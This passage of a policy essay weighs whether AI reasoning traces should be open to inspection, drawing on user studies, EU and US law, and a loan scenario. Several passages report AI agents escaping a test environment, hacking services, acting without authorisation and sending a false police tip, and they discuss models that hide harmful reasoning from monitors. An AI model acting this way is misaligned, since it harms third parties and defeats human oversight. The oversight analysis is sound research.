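The participants' opinions of the raw traces were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They also rated the raw trace as helpful less often than the one-sided argument, which came from a model that had taken no part in the original reasoning. A company that chose the explanation format its customers rated most helpful might therefore end up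 with the more persuasive one.

The summaries are particularly relevant to commercial products, which show customers nothing more detailed. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, 52% of judgements were correct with a summary and 62% with the raw trace. These groups were small, but the result does not support the idea that a summary is as useful as the raw trace.

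#### When people know something the AI does not

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two scores, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Each participant made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

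One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief version, and a third saw a longer one. The researchers had rewritten the text from Gemini's reasoning, so it was more like the summaries in commercial products than a raw trace. When participants had the extra score, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the longer one. The extra score improved their accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one.

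In this experiment, the rise in reliance was misplaced because people followed the AI more often on decisions where they had better information than it did. The extra score improved their decisions less when the AI's reasoning was visible, perhaps partly because visible reasoning had already helped them slightly when they and the AI had the same information. But the extra score also reduced their agreement with the AI less when the reasoning was visible, which suggests that they gave too little weight to what they knew.

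Judging an agent's message before reading its reasoning trace may be only a partial safeguard, because the participants made their own decisions first and the reasoning still influenced their final decisions.

Confidence can also rise without a gain in accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy improved after they saw the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further.

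#### Finding a mistake in the steps

Visible reasoning is more helpful when readers can check the individual steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited through university classes. Participants looked at short solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one deliberate error. GPT-5 had written the solutions in six formats, including a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by a solution, and a series of smaller problems.

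Participants checked solutions most accurately when they saw plain step-by-step reasoning, but the plan-and-solution format was the most popular. With step-by-step reasoning, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With the plan-and-solution format, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions. When the problem was split into smaller ones, they found 90.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 20.8% of correct solutions.

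The rate was 60.0% for direct answers, but this comparison is less informative because a direct answer has few steps in which to locate an error. GPT-5 wrote the solutions on request, and they averaged about four steps. Commercial models produce much longer raw traces, so the 95.5% rate does not measure how well a person would do with a 12,000-token trace.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because their participants differed in how well they could check the AI's reasoning. Lim and colleagues gave people short steps they could check. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants could not solve, and the hiring experiment gave people information that the AI's argument left out. A travel company employee with the fare rules open could use the booking agent's trace to find where it went wrong. The same trace might only reassure a customer who has nothing but the agent's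 claim that the fare is "flexible" and therefore refundable.

### What deployers lose in debugging and complaints

Deployers have a stronger motive than customers to see the reasoning, because they have to find and fix faults. Developers complained in 2025 after Google stopped showing raw reasoning, and OpenAI's customers had a similar problem with summaries in July 2026.

*Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a discussion thread, reports that users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped receiving reasoning summaries on 9 July and saw an empty placeholder instead. The developer who started the thread collected reports from users of Codex and two other coding tools that relied on the same service. The maintainers of those two tools traced the fault to OpenAI's servers. The developer found no announcement of the change in the Codex release notes.

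The placeholders later disappeared, but the summaries contained only headings. The developer gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same coin puzzle through Codex and through the paid API, requesting detailed summaries both times. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The API returned full paragraphs, including one about wording the instructions so that nobody would confuse the left and right pans.

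A developer can see from a heading what the agent is working on, but not what it has decided. Someone watching Codex could see that it was analysing the second weighing, but not that it had misunderstood a result. The developer who wrote the post wanted the detailed summaries back because they gave useful context while Codex was working. This is one person's report, but the post includes the commands for both runs, so other developers could repeat the comparison.

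Without the agent's reasoning, the travel company mainly has a harder time choosing a fix. If the reasoning included doubt about the ticket but the agent proceeded anyway, it might have to open the fare rules before offering a refundable ticket. If the reasoning never distinguished "flexible" from "refundable", adding a definition of "flexible" to the instructions might be enough. The company's engineers have to test both fixes. Running the original agent and the two revised versions 100 times each would cost only about $75 in output tokens, at the $0.25 per request in the billing example, but the engineers would also need a safe copy of the booking system and somebody to check the 300 results. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 bookings would take far more runs.

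Raw traces would also help the company look for related faults. It can already search its logs for customers who bought a "flexible" fare after the agent called it refundable. With the traces, it could also search for other cases in which the agent noted that it was unsure about something, such as a baggage allowance or a visa requirement, and didn't check. Those cases might have nothing in common in the action log.

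The company needs less information to handle the Lisbon complaint itself, because its saved records are enough to justify an apology and a refund. But it cannot truthfully tell the customer that the agent "misunderstood" the fare, even if a summary of the reasoning suggests so. If the customer asks why the agent acted as it did, the accurate reply is that the company knows what the agent did but cannot see its reasoning, even if the law entitles the customer to an explanation.

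## What the law requires companies to record and explain

The Lisbon customer may well be owed a refund, but probably has no legal right to learn why the booking agent called the fare refundable. European rights to an explanation apply to decisions about a person, such as refusing someone a loan, and describing a fare wrongly is not that kind of decision. None of the main European or American AI laws expressly gives customers or deployers a right to read a model's reasoning trace.

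### Four separate duties

The law may require a company to keep logs, explain a decision to the person it affects, give documents to a regulator, or publish information about safety. All four duties are called transparency, but meeting one does little to meet the others. For example, a bank could keep complete logs of its loan applications without ever telling an applicant why it refused her.

In Europe, the duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are two state laws on the safety of the most advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

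| Duty | Main source | Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Explain a decision | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | Not as such | Not as such | Not as such |
| Give documents to a regulator | AI Act and GDPR | Probably, if a copy exists | Probably | Yes |
| Publish safety information | SB 53; RAISE Act | No | No | No |

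### Logs and instructions under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Most of these fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and judging a person's creditworthiness, but not booking flights.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, which must record, for example, when each use began and ended. Developers of other high-risk systems, such as those used for loans, have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

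Nobody has tested in court whether a passage in a reasoning trace is an "event". A regulator could argue that it is, because a note that an application lacks a required document is the kind of record that helps identify a risk. A company could reply that events are things the system receives, does or produces, not the reasoning in between. The company's reading seems more natural, since the article never mentions reasoning.

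A log that meets Article 12 as the company interprets it could still leave out much of what an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together. It says many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper calls for better records of how people and the system interact, which is a separate demand from access to the model's reasoning.

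activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer, the company that uses the system. Each duty covers only logs under that company's control. This wording doesn't clearly cover an encrypted reasoning block, which the deployer has but cannot read. Even if the block counts as a log, the deployer could comply by keeping it for six months without learning anything from it.

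Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, and the period must suit the system's purpose. A borrower might not discover for a year that a bank treated her unfairly, which is an argument for keeping loan records longer. Banks must also store the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant. A supplier could argue that a reasoning summary is enough, but the deployer might answer that it cannot interpret a recommendation properly if the summary omits the reason for it.

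The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it. Because the article refers to the interpretation tools "available", it is hard to read as a duty to provide new ones. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The hiring experiment suggests that a supplier could make this requirement harder to meet by displaying more reasoning.

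#### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

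If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the new date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank has no such deadline. A bank that launched a loan tool in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until it significantly redesigned the tool. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. The Omnibus does not specify whether it does, which matters because providers release new models several times a year.

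### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank could give such an explanation without having seen the model's reasoning, by describing its lending rules and how it used the model's recommendation in applying them.

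It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the consolidated timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody has to explain anything. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Even if she is right, the exemption for older systems might defeat her claim.

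The GDPR offers a similar right that is already in force. A person subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues in a commentary that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 does add protection where AI tools advise people, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for consumers to challenge a decision.

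#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the leading case on the GDPR right, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had reached the score. The information it did disclose suggested that her credit was very good, and it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

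An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule. With these she could have checked whether the company's account was true. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much the law required the company to disclose.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company could do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could understand either.

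A raw trace of 12,000 tokens would probably fail as an explanation for the same reason. A short summary might also fail if it was wrong, because the words "actually applied" refer to the real procedure, which even a raw trace may not reflect faithfully. A bank that copied a reasoning summary into a letter could give the applicant an account that was clear and concise but false. The Court was considering a scoring system with defined factors, and it has not ruled on how a company should explain a language model whose procedure even its developer cannot fully describe.

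The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A company therefore could not end a dispute simply by calling a trace confidential. But the procedure covers only information the person would otherwise have a right to see, so a company could still argue that a proper explanation doesn't require the trace.

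An applicant may also be able to obtain the trace by requesting her personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them, and the judgment confirms that this right extends to a credit profile the company itself has produced. A sentence in a trace such as "her income looks unstable" is clearly about the applicant, so she could argue that she is entitled to it as her own data, subject to other people's rights and to trade secrets. The argument is plausible but untested.

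The EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields expected agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

### What regulators and evaluators can demand

Regulators can ask for far more than customers can. The Omnibus made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole enforcer of the AI Act for most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and the Claude app. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can also order the company to preserve any data the office considers necessary, a power that METR lacks.

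These powers are broad enough to cover a raw trace, although the text does not mention one. The office can bring in independent auditors, and it can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it ignores a binding order. Its inspectors can enter only premises within the EU, so it would have to rely on orders to obtain traces stored on American servers. It can use the powers only to enforce duties that already apply, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

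#### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, a separate chapter of the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documents for the AI Office and give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. That information describes the model in general, not how it handled a particular request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

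Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), mentions reasoning traces directly, which is unusual for an official document. Its examples of how to monitor a released model include watching chains of thought that outsiders cannot see.

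The chapter also commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, "if available"
- the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought where available.

The phrase "if available" is ambiguous. It could excuse a company only when the model writes no reasoning or nobody has kept it, but a company might claim that it also covers reasoning never shown to customers. The narrower reading fits better, because the same measure treats hidden chains of thought as worth monitoring. Signatories also don't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

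A signatory also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and those rules may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. This limit applies to testing models already on the market. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so the limit does not conflict with OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about the model.

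Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any run that materially affected its view of a risk, and supply more samples if the office asks. The chapter doesn't specify whether samples must include the hidden reasoning. Even if they did, five samples would be unlikely to show behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs.

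The code gives no rights to the travel company or to anyone else who only uses a model. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Following one does not by itself create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish information. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use an outside evaluator or to give one any particular access.

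Companies may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish if they keep the full version for five years and, where they can, describe and justify the deletions. This rule does not require them to keep customers' logs.

SB 53's incident rules come closest to covering reasoning traces. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The raw trace might well contain the best evidence of deception. But the company decides whether its evidence shows an incident, and the state receives a short plain statement of what happened.

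New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety plan, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives customers a right to see how a model reached an answer.

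A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 to set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. As introduced, it would require developers of the largest models to supply what the programme asked for, which could include code, training data and the model's parameters. Reasoning traces aren't on the list, but with the parameters the programme could run the model and read new traces. The bill would give this access to the government's programme, not to independent evaluators in general. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

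### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in Ireland has used an American company's hidden-reasoning model to build a tool for screening personal loan applications. A woman applies for €15,000. The model recommends refusal and gives her high debts as the reason. A loan officer who has overturned only two of the last 1,000 recommendations confirms the refusal. The raw trace, which the bank cannot read, also mentions an eleven-month gap in her employment, during which she was on maternity leave.

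#### What the bank owes the applicant

The GDPR right applies if the decision was solely automated. The bank will argue that its loan officer made the decision. The applicant will answer that an officer who almost never disagrees with the model's recommendation is not really deciding. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA gives her some support. The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is still unsettled how much a person must do before a decision based on a language model's recommendation counts as a human one.

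The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a clear explanation and a human review of the decision when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. From December 2027, the lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system if the AI Act covers the tool. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules moved to that date.

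If the bank repeats that her debts were too high, it may be giving her the wrong reason. It can check without the trace by running her application many times, with and without the gap in her employment. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the gap and in 30 of 100 without it, the gap mattered. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court suggested a similar kind of explanation, based on how different data would have changed the result. But somebody at the bank has to think of testing the gap, which the trace would have pointed to.

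#### What the model's provider owes the bank

For now, the bank is entitled mostly to what its contract promises, and for current commercial models that is at most a summary of the model's reasoning. If the provider handles the applicant's data on the bank's behalf, the GDPR also requires it to help the bank answer her requests. Whether that help includes decrypting a reasoning trace is untested.

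The situation should improve in December 2027. The AI Act treats whoever puts a system into service under their own name as its provider, so the bank would be both the provider and the deployer of the loan tool. The bank and the model company would then need a written agreement setting out the information and technical access the bank requires to comply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But the Act leaves the two companies to agree on what is necessary, and a small bank has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

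The bank would be worse off if it had used an ordinary business chatbot for loans. The chatbot's maker would normally have to hand over documents and provide targeted technical access, but it can avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

#### What the authorities can obtain

Ireland's data protection authority has the best chance of reading the trace, because the GDPR lets it demand information from both the bank and a company that processes data for the bank. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the same company owed the explanation and held the secret. Here the bank would owe the explanation, but its supplier would hold the secret. The authority could question the supplier directly, so it would not have to rely on the bank to get an answer.

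A body that enforces equality law could have more trouble getting the trace, even though a refusal because of maternity leave may well be sex discrimination. The amended AI Act lets it ask the authority that supervises the system for documents that companies create or keep under the Act. It could ask for the trace this way if the trace counts as an Article 12 log. Otherwise, it would have to rely on other laws.

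All of these routes work only if a copy has survived. The bank can improve the odds by saving the encrypted reasoning block with the application, because the provider might still be able to decrypt it when an authority asks.

An American bank would face a simpler rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulations. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This duty applies whether or not a person made the decision, with no exception for a lender that cannot read its own model's reasoning.

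## Should inspectable reasoning be required?

Some regulators can already demand a reasoning trace, but customers, deployers and independent auditors have no general legal right to one. Lawmakers could create that right in several forms. Letting vetted auditors read a few hundred traces in private would have very different effects from making companies publish them all, so anyone who argues for requiring access has to specify who would read the traces and why.

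### The argument from oversight

The main argument for a duty concerns agents powerful enough to do serious damage:

1. Powerful agents need independent oversight.
2. Overseers cannot identify some failures from outputs and actions alone.
3. Reasoning traces help to identify those failures.
4. Companies do not reliably give access to traces voluntarily.
5. Therefore, the law should require access.

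#### Powerful agents need independent oversight

A critic could argue that the money for outside oversight would do more good inside the companies. A provider can read all of its agents' reasoning, knows how it trained them and stands to lose customers if they do harm. Outsiders start with less knowledge, may leak what they learn and also make mistakes. In July 2026, for instance, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

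Other incidents in 2026 count against leaving oversight to the companies. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that independent researchers discovered this only recently. OpenAI may have missed the attack or known about it and said nothing, but outsiders brought it to light. O'Keefe and Winter also describe Google's Gemini breaking out of another organisation's test environment and hacking several companies. AISI says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. AISI's own accident is a reason to control how outsiders run agents, but an auditor who only reads the record of a finished run cannot cause that kind of accident.

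The premise applies only to dangerous agents. If the booking agent misdescribes a fare, a refund can repair the harm, so this argument does not entitle outside auditors to see the agent's reasoning.

#### Outputs and actions are not always enough

Overseers might not need to see an agent's reasoning if they can block a harmful action, as payment software could, or rerun the task to find which input caused it.

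Blocking actions and rerunning the model both have limits. A block stops only the actions that somebody thought to forbid, and Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false police tip did not forbid submitting forms. Rerunning a model requires a working copy of it, which the Hugging Face investigators did not have for about 95% of the agents.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that an overseer needs to watch both an agent's reasoning and its actions. If nobody can read its reasoning, the agent could carefully plan actions that look harmless. It could also do obvious harm with little planning if nobody watches its actions.

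The premise therefore holds for failures that depend on what the agent knew or planned, but not for claims that an auditor can settle from complete records, such as whether a person approved every large payment.

#### Traces help to identify those failures

The evidence for this premise is getting weaker. AISI's December 2026 results and OpenAI's November study both indicate that models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. A law drafted now might take effect after reasoning traces have become much less useful for monitoring.

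The decline has been uneven so far. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than its earlier models, but described its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". For traces of the same length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

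OpenAI has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running. This is the company's judgement of its own tool after the event, but it is plausible because the outside investigators found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Regulators could test this premise regularly. Davies and Bearman want developers to report "uplift", meaning how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, though they use different tests. If the gap became small, Davies and Bearman would reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving readable reasoning. A legislature could similarly make any requirement for inspectable reasoning lapse unless a regulator confirmed every two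 years that traces still improved detection. If the gap shrank, the regulator would need to find out whether monitoring of actions had improved, which would be good news, or traces had become less informative.

#### Companies do not reliably give access voluntarily

Companies have given outsiders access and information without a law requiring it. Four of them gave METR raw traces, and OpenAI let investigators into its offices and published the results showing that Astra was harder to monitor. A legal minimum might reduce access if companies that now offer more cut back to what the law required.

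AI companies have mostly kept the right to refuse requests for access. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has said that it "may" grant access to raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to their assessment of risk. Evaluators cannot enforce either statement. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, says that outsiders need information to judge "whether companies are telling the truth".

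Competition further weakens voluntary promises. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to a developer of keeping a model's reasoning readable. A developer that bears this cost may lose business if a rival can get the same performance for less money from a model that doesn't reason in words. Each developer therefore has a reason not to bear the cost alone, even though all of them might prefer that everyone did.

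Bad publicity may not be enough to change this. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra attracted a lot of scrutiny, but Davies and Bearman point out that the company released the model anyway.

#### From unreliable access to a legal duty

The conclusion holds only if requiring inspectable reasoning would do more good than harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A duty built around reasoning traces is especially likely to go out of date, because the way models reason is changing.

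SB 53 is meant to avoid the dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence that can inform later policy. A duty to preserve traces and show them to auditors would serve the same purpose, and it would be easier to reverse than a rule about how companies must build their models.

The argument justifies access to reasoning traces only for people who oversee dangerous systems, not for ordinary customers or the public.

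### Reasons for the people affected

A second argument is about fairness. An article in Just Security on AI in national security lists the requirement to justify decisions as a value of public law, along with legality and accountability. Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* warns that, without safeguards in federal law, AI "renders power illegible to the public". This argument applies even when the system is not dangerous. For example, a woman whose city uses software to refuse her housing benefit deserves a reason.

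The reasoning trace may be a poor way to explain the decision to her. A public body's reasons are the grounds it is prepared to defend on appeal, while a trace is working text that may include guesses the model later dropped. Suppose the model considers whether the woman is hiding income, finds no sign of it, and recommends refusal because her savings are above the limit. If the city sent her the trace, she would read an accusation that nobody is making and might spend her appeal answering it. A two-sentence letter citing the savings limit and the bank statement would serve her better, provided it gave the real reason.

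AI products can write explanations separately from their reasoning traces. Zohny (2025), in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, describes AMIE, a Google medical system that writes diagnoses and care plans with step-by-step justifications and citations to clinical guidelines. Zohny argues that AMIE is in some ways more transparent than a human clinician. A doctor can look up the cited guideline and decide whether it supports the plan. But AMIE writes these justifications for clinicians to read, so the example supports requiring explanations more than it supports requiring disclosure of raw reasoning.

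A good justification can still hide the real cause of a decision, as in the loan case, where the bank cited the applicant's debts but the trace also mentioned her maternity leave. The trace would be most useful to an appeal body or regulator checking the official reason.

Courts may be an exception. R Street's *How (and how not) to fix AI* supports transparency requirements for algorithms that assess risk in criminal justice, even if those requirements reveal little about how advanced systems work. Its reason is the public's long-standing interest in close scrutiny of the courts. On that view, a defendant's lawyer might be entitled to see a system's reasoning trace even if it was a poor guide to what caused the risk score.

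### Verification for customers

Buyers object to paying for reasoning they cannot see. The Social Science Research Council post made this point about developers who paid for o1's hidden reasoning, and argued that businesses using AI in critical applications should have access to full reasoning traces.

A trace would give customers limited help. The travel company could count the tokens in a 12,000-token trace and compare the total with its bill, but it could not tell whether the model had written all of them, because a provider that inflated the count could pad the text to match. The trace also would not prove that the provider had run the model it advertised. Reading the trace might not protect the company's own customers from bad answers either, since participants in the study by Palod and colleagues accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when shown the raw trace.

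Reasoning traces are more useful to deployers that want to find faults, because they can compare the reasoning with their own tool results. But the case for a legal right to traces is weaker in ordinary business contracts, because a travel company that wants readable reasoning can run an open-weight model or use a host that returns the text, as long as those models do the job well enough. The case is stronger for a bank, because the bank's decisions affect people who didn't choose its AI supplier.

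### Objections to a duty

#### Tidy but misleading traces

Korbak and colleagues considered asking developers to show reasoning to users, who could then report problems. They warned that this could pressure developers to train the reasoning to "look safe" in order to avoid legal and reputational risks, but they took no position. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for much the same reason.

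Confidentiality removes most of the reputational risk, but a company would still have a motive to tidy traces that a regulator could use against it. Lawmakers could require companies to disclose whether they had trained a model to make its reasoning look better. But Davies and Bearman note that outsiders often cannot verify claims about training pressure, and that developers are reluctant to share details of their training.

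A ban on training models' reasoning could also go too far. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of training on reasoning could make models substantially safer. A law that required reasoning traces to stay in their present form might rule out those methods.

#### A move away from written reasoning

Delaney and colleagues fear that competition will push developers towards models that don't reason in human language. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said a move to such designs was probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. Neither source blames disclosure rules, but a rule that covered only written reasoning would give developers another reason to switch, since they would have less to disclose if their models wrote less.

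That extra incentive would probably be small compared with the savings in computing. Some developers may already be moving away from written reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

A duty that also covered unwritten reasoning could avoid rewarding developers for moving away from written reasoning. In a proposal summarised by Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would require developers to show that any such move does not make their models harder to monitor. Developers could still adopt designs that reason without writing, but they would have to provide this evidence in place of written reasoning traces.

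#### Trade secrets and private data

Davies and Bearman say developers can legitimately worry that others will train on their traces or that the traces will reveal dangerous information. They quote Anthropic's statement that information about architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Redwood Research admits that its proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property, but considers this strongly in the public interest.

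The more traces leave a company's control, the more it would lose, so the risk is small when an auditor reads a few hundred on the company's premises. Privacy is harder to protect, because a single trace can expose a customer's medical condition or password. Requiring companies to keep traces for years would also create a store of private information that might not otherwise exist.

#### False assurance

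Korbak and colleagues warn against "a false sense of safety", because a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations and write only harmless text. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitors may miss misbehaviour when the model's reasoning is almost the only evidence of it.

A legal duty could make this worse by giving clean traces official status. If an accredited auditor reported that 500 traces from a loan tool contained no sign of discrimination, the bank might stop testing the tool with altered applications, even though those tests could reveal bias that the traces don't show. The law could limit this risk by barring auditors from treating a lack of evidence in traces as proof of fairness. The auditor could then report that the 500 traces showed no sign of discrimination, but could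 not certify the tool as fair on that basis.

### Six possible duties compared

| Duty | Who sees what | When | Main cost | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone sees raw traces | At once | Easier copying of models; loss of privacy | All four |
| Access for deployers | A business sees traces from its own account | At once or on request | Checking requests and customers' identities | All four, with less public exposure |
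| Confidential access for accredited auditors | Vetted auditors see selected traces | Before release and at regular audits | Secure premises and skilled staff | False assurance; some pressure to tidy traces; a small risk of leaks |
| Sealed retention | Investigators see the traces from one event | After a serious incident | Secure storage | Private data; some pressure to tidy traces |
| Tamper-evident action logs | Auditors and investigators see tool calls and results | During audits and after incidents | A second, independent record | Private data; false assurance about motives |
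| Published monitorability scores | Anyone sees test results | At each release | Repeated testing | False assurance; training to the test |

#### Publication and access for deployers

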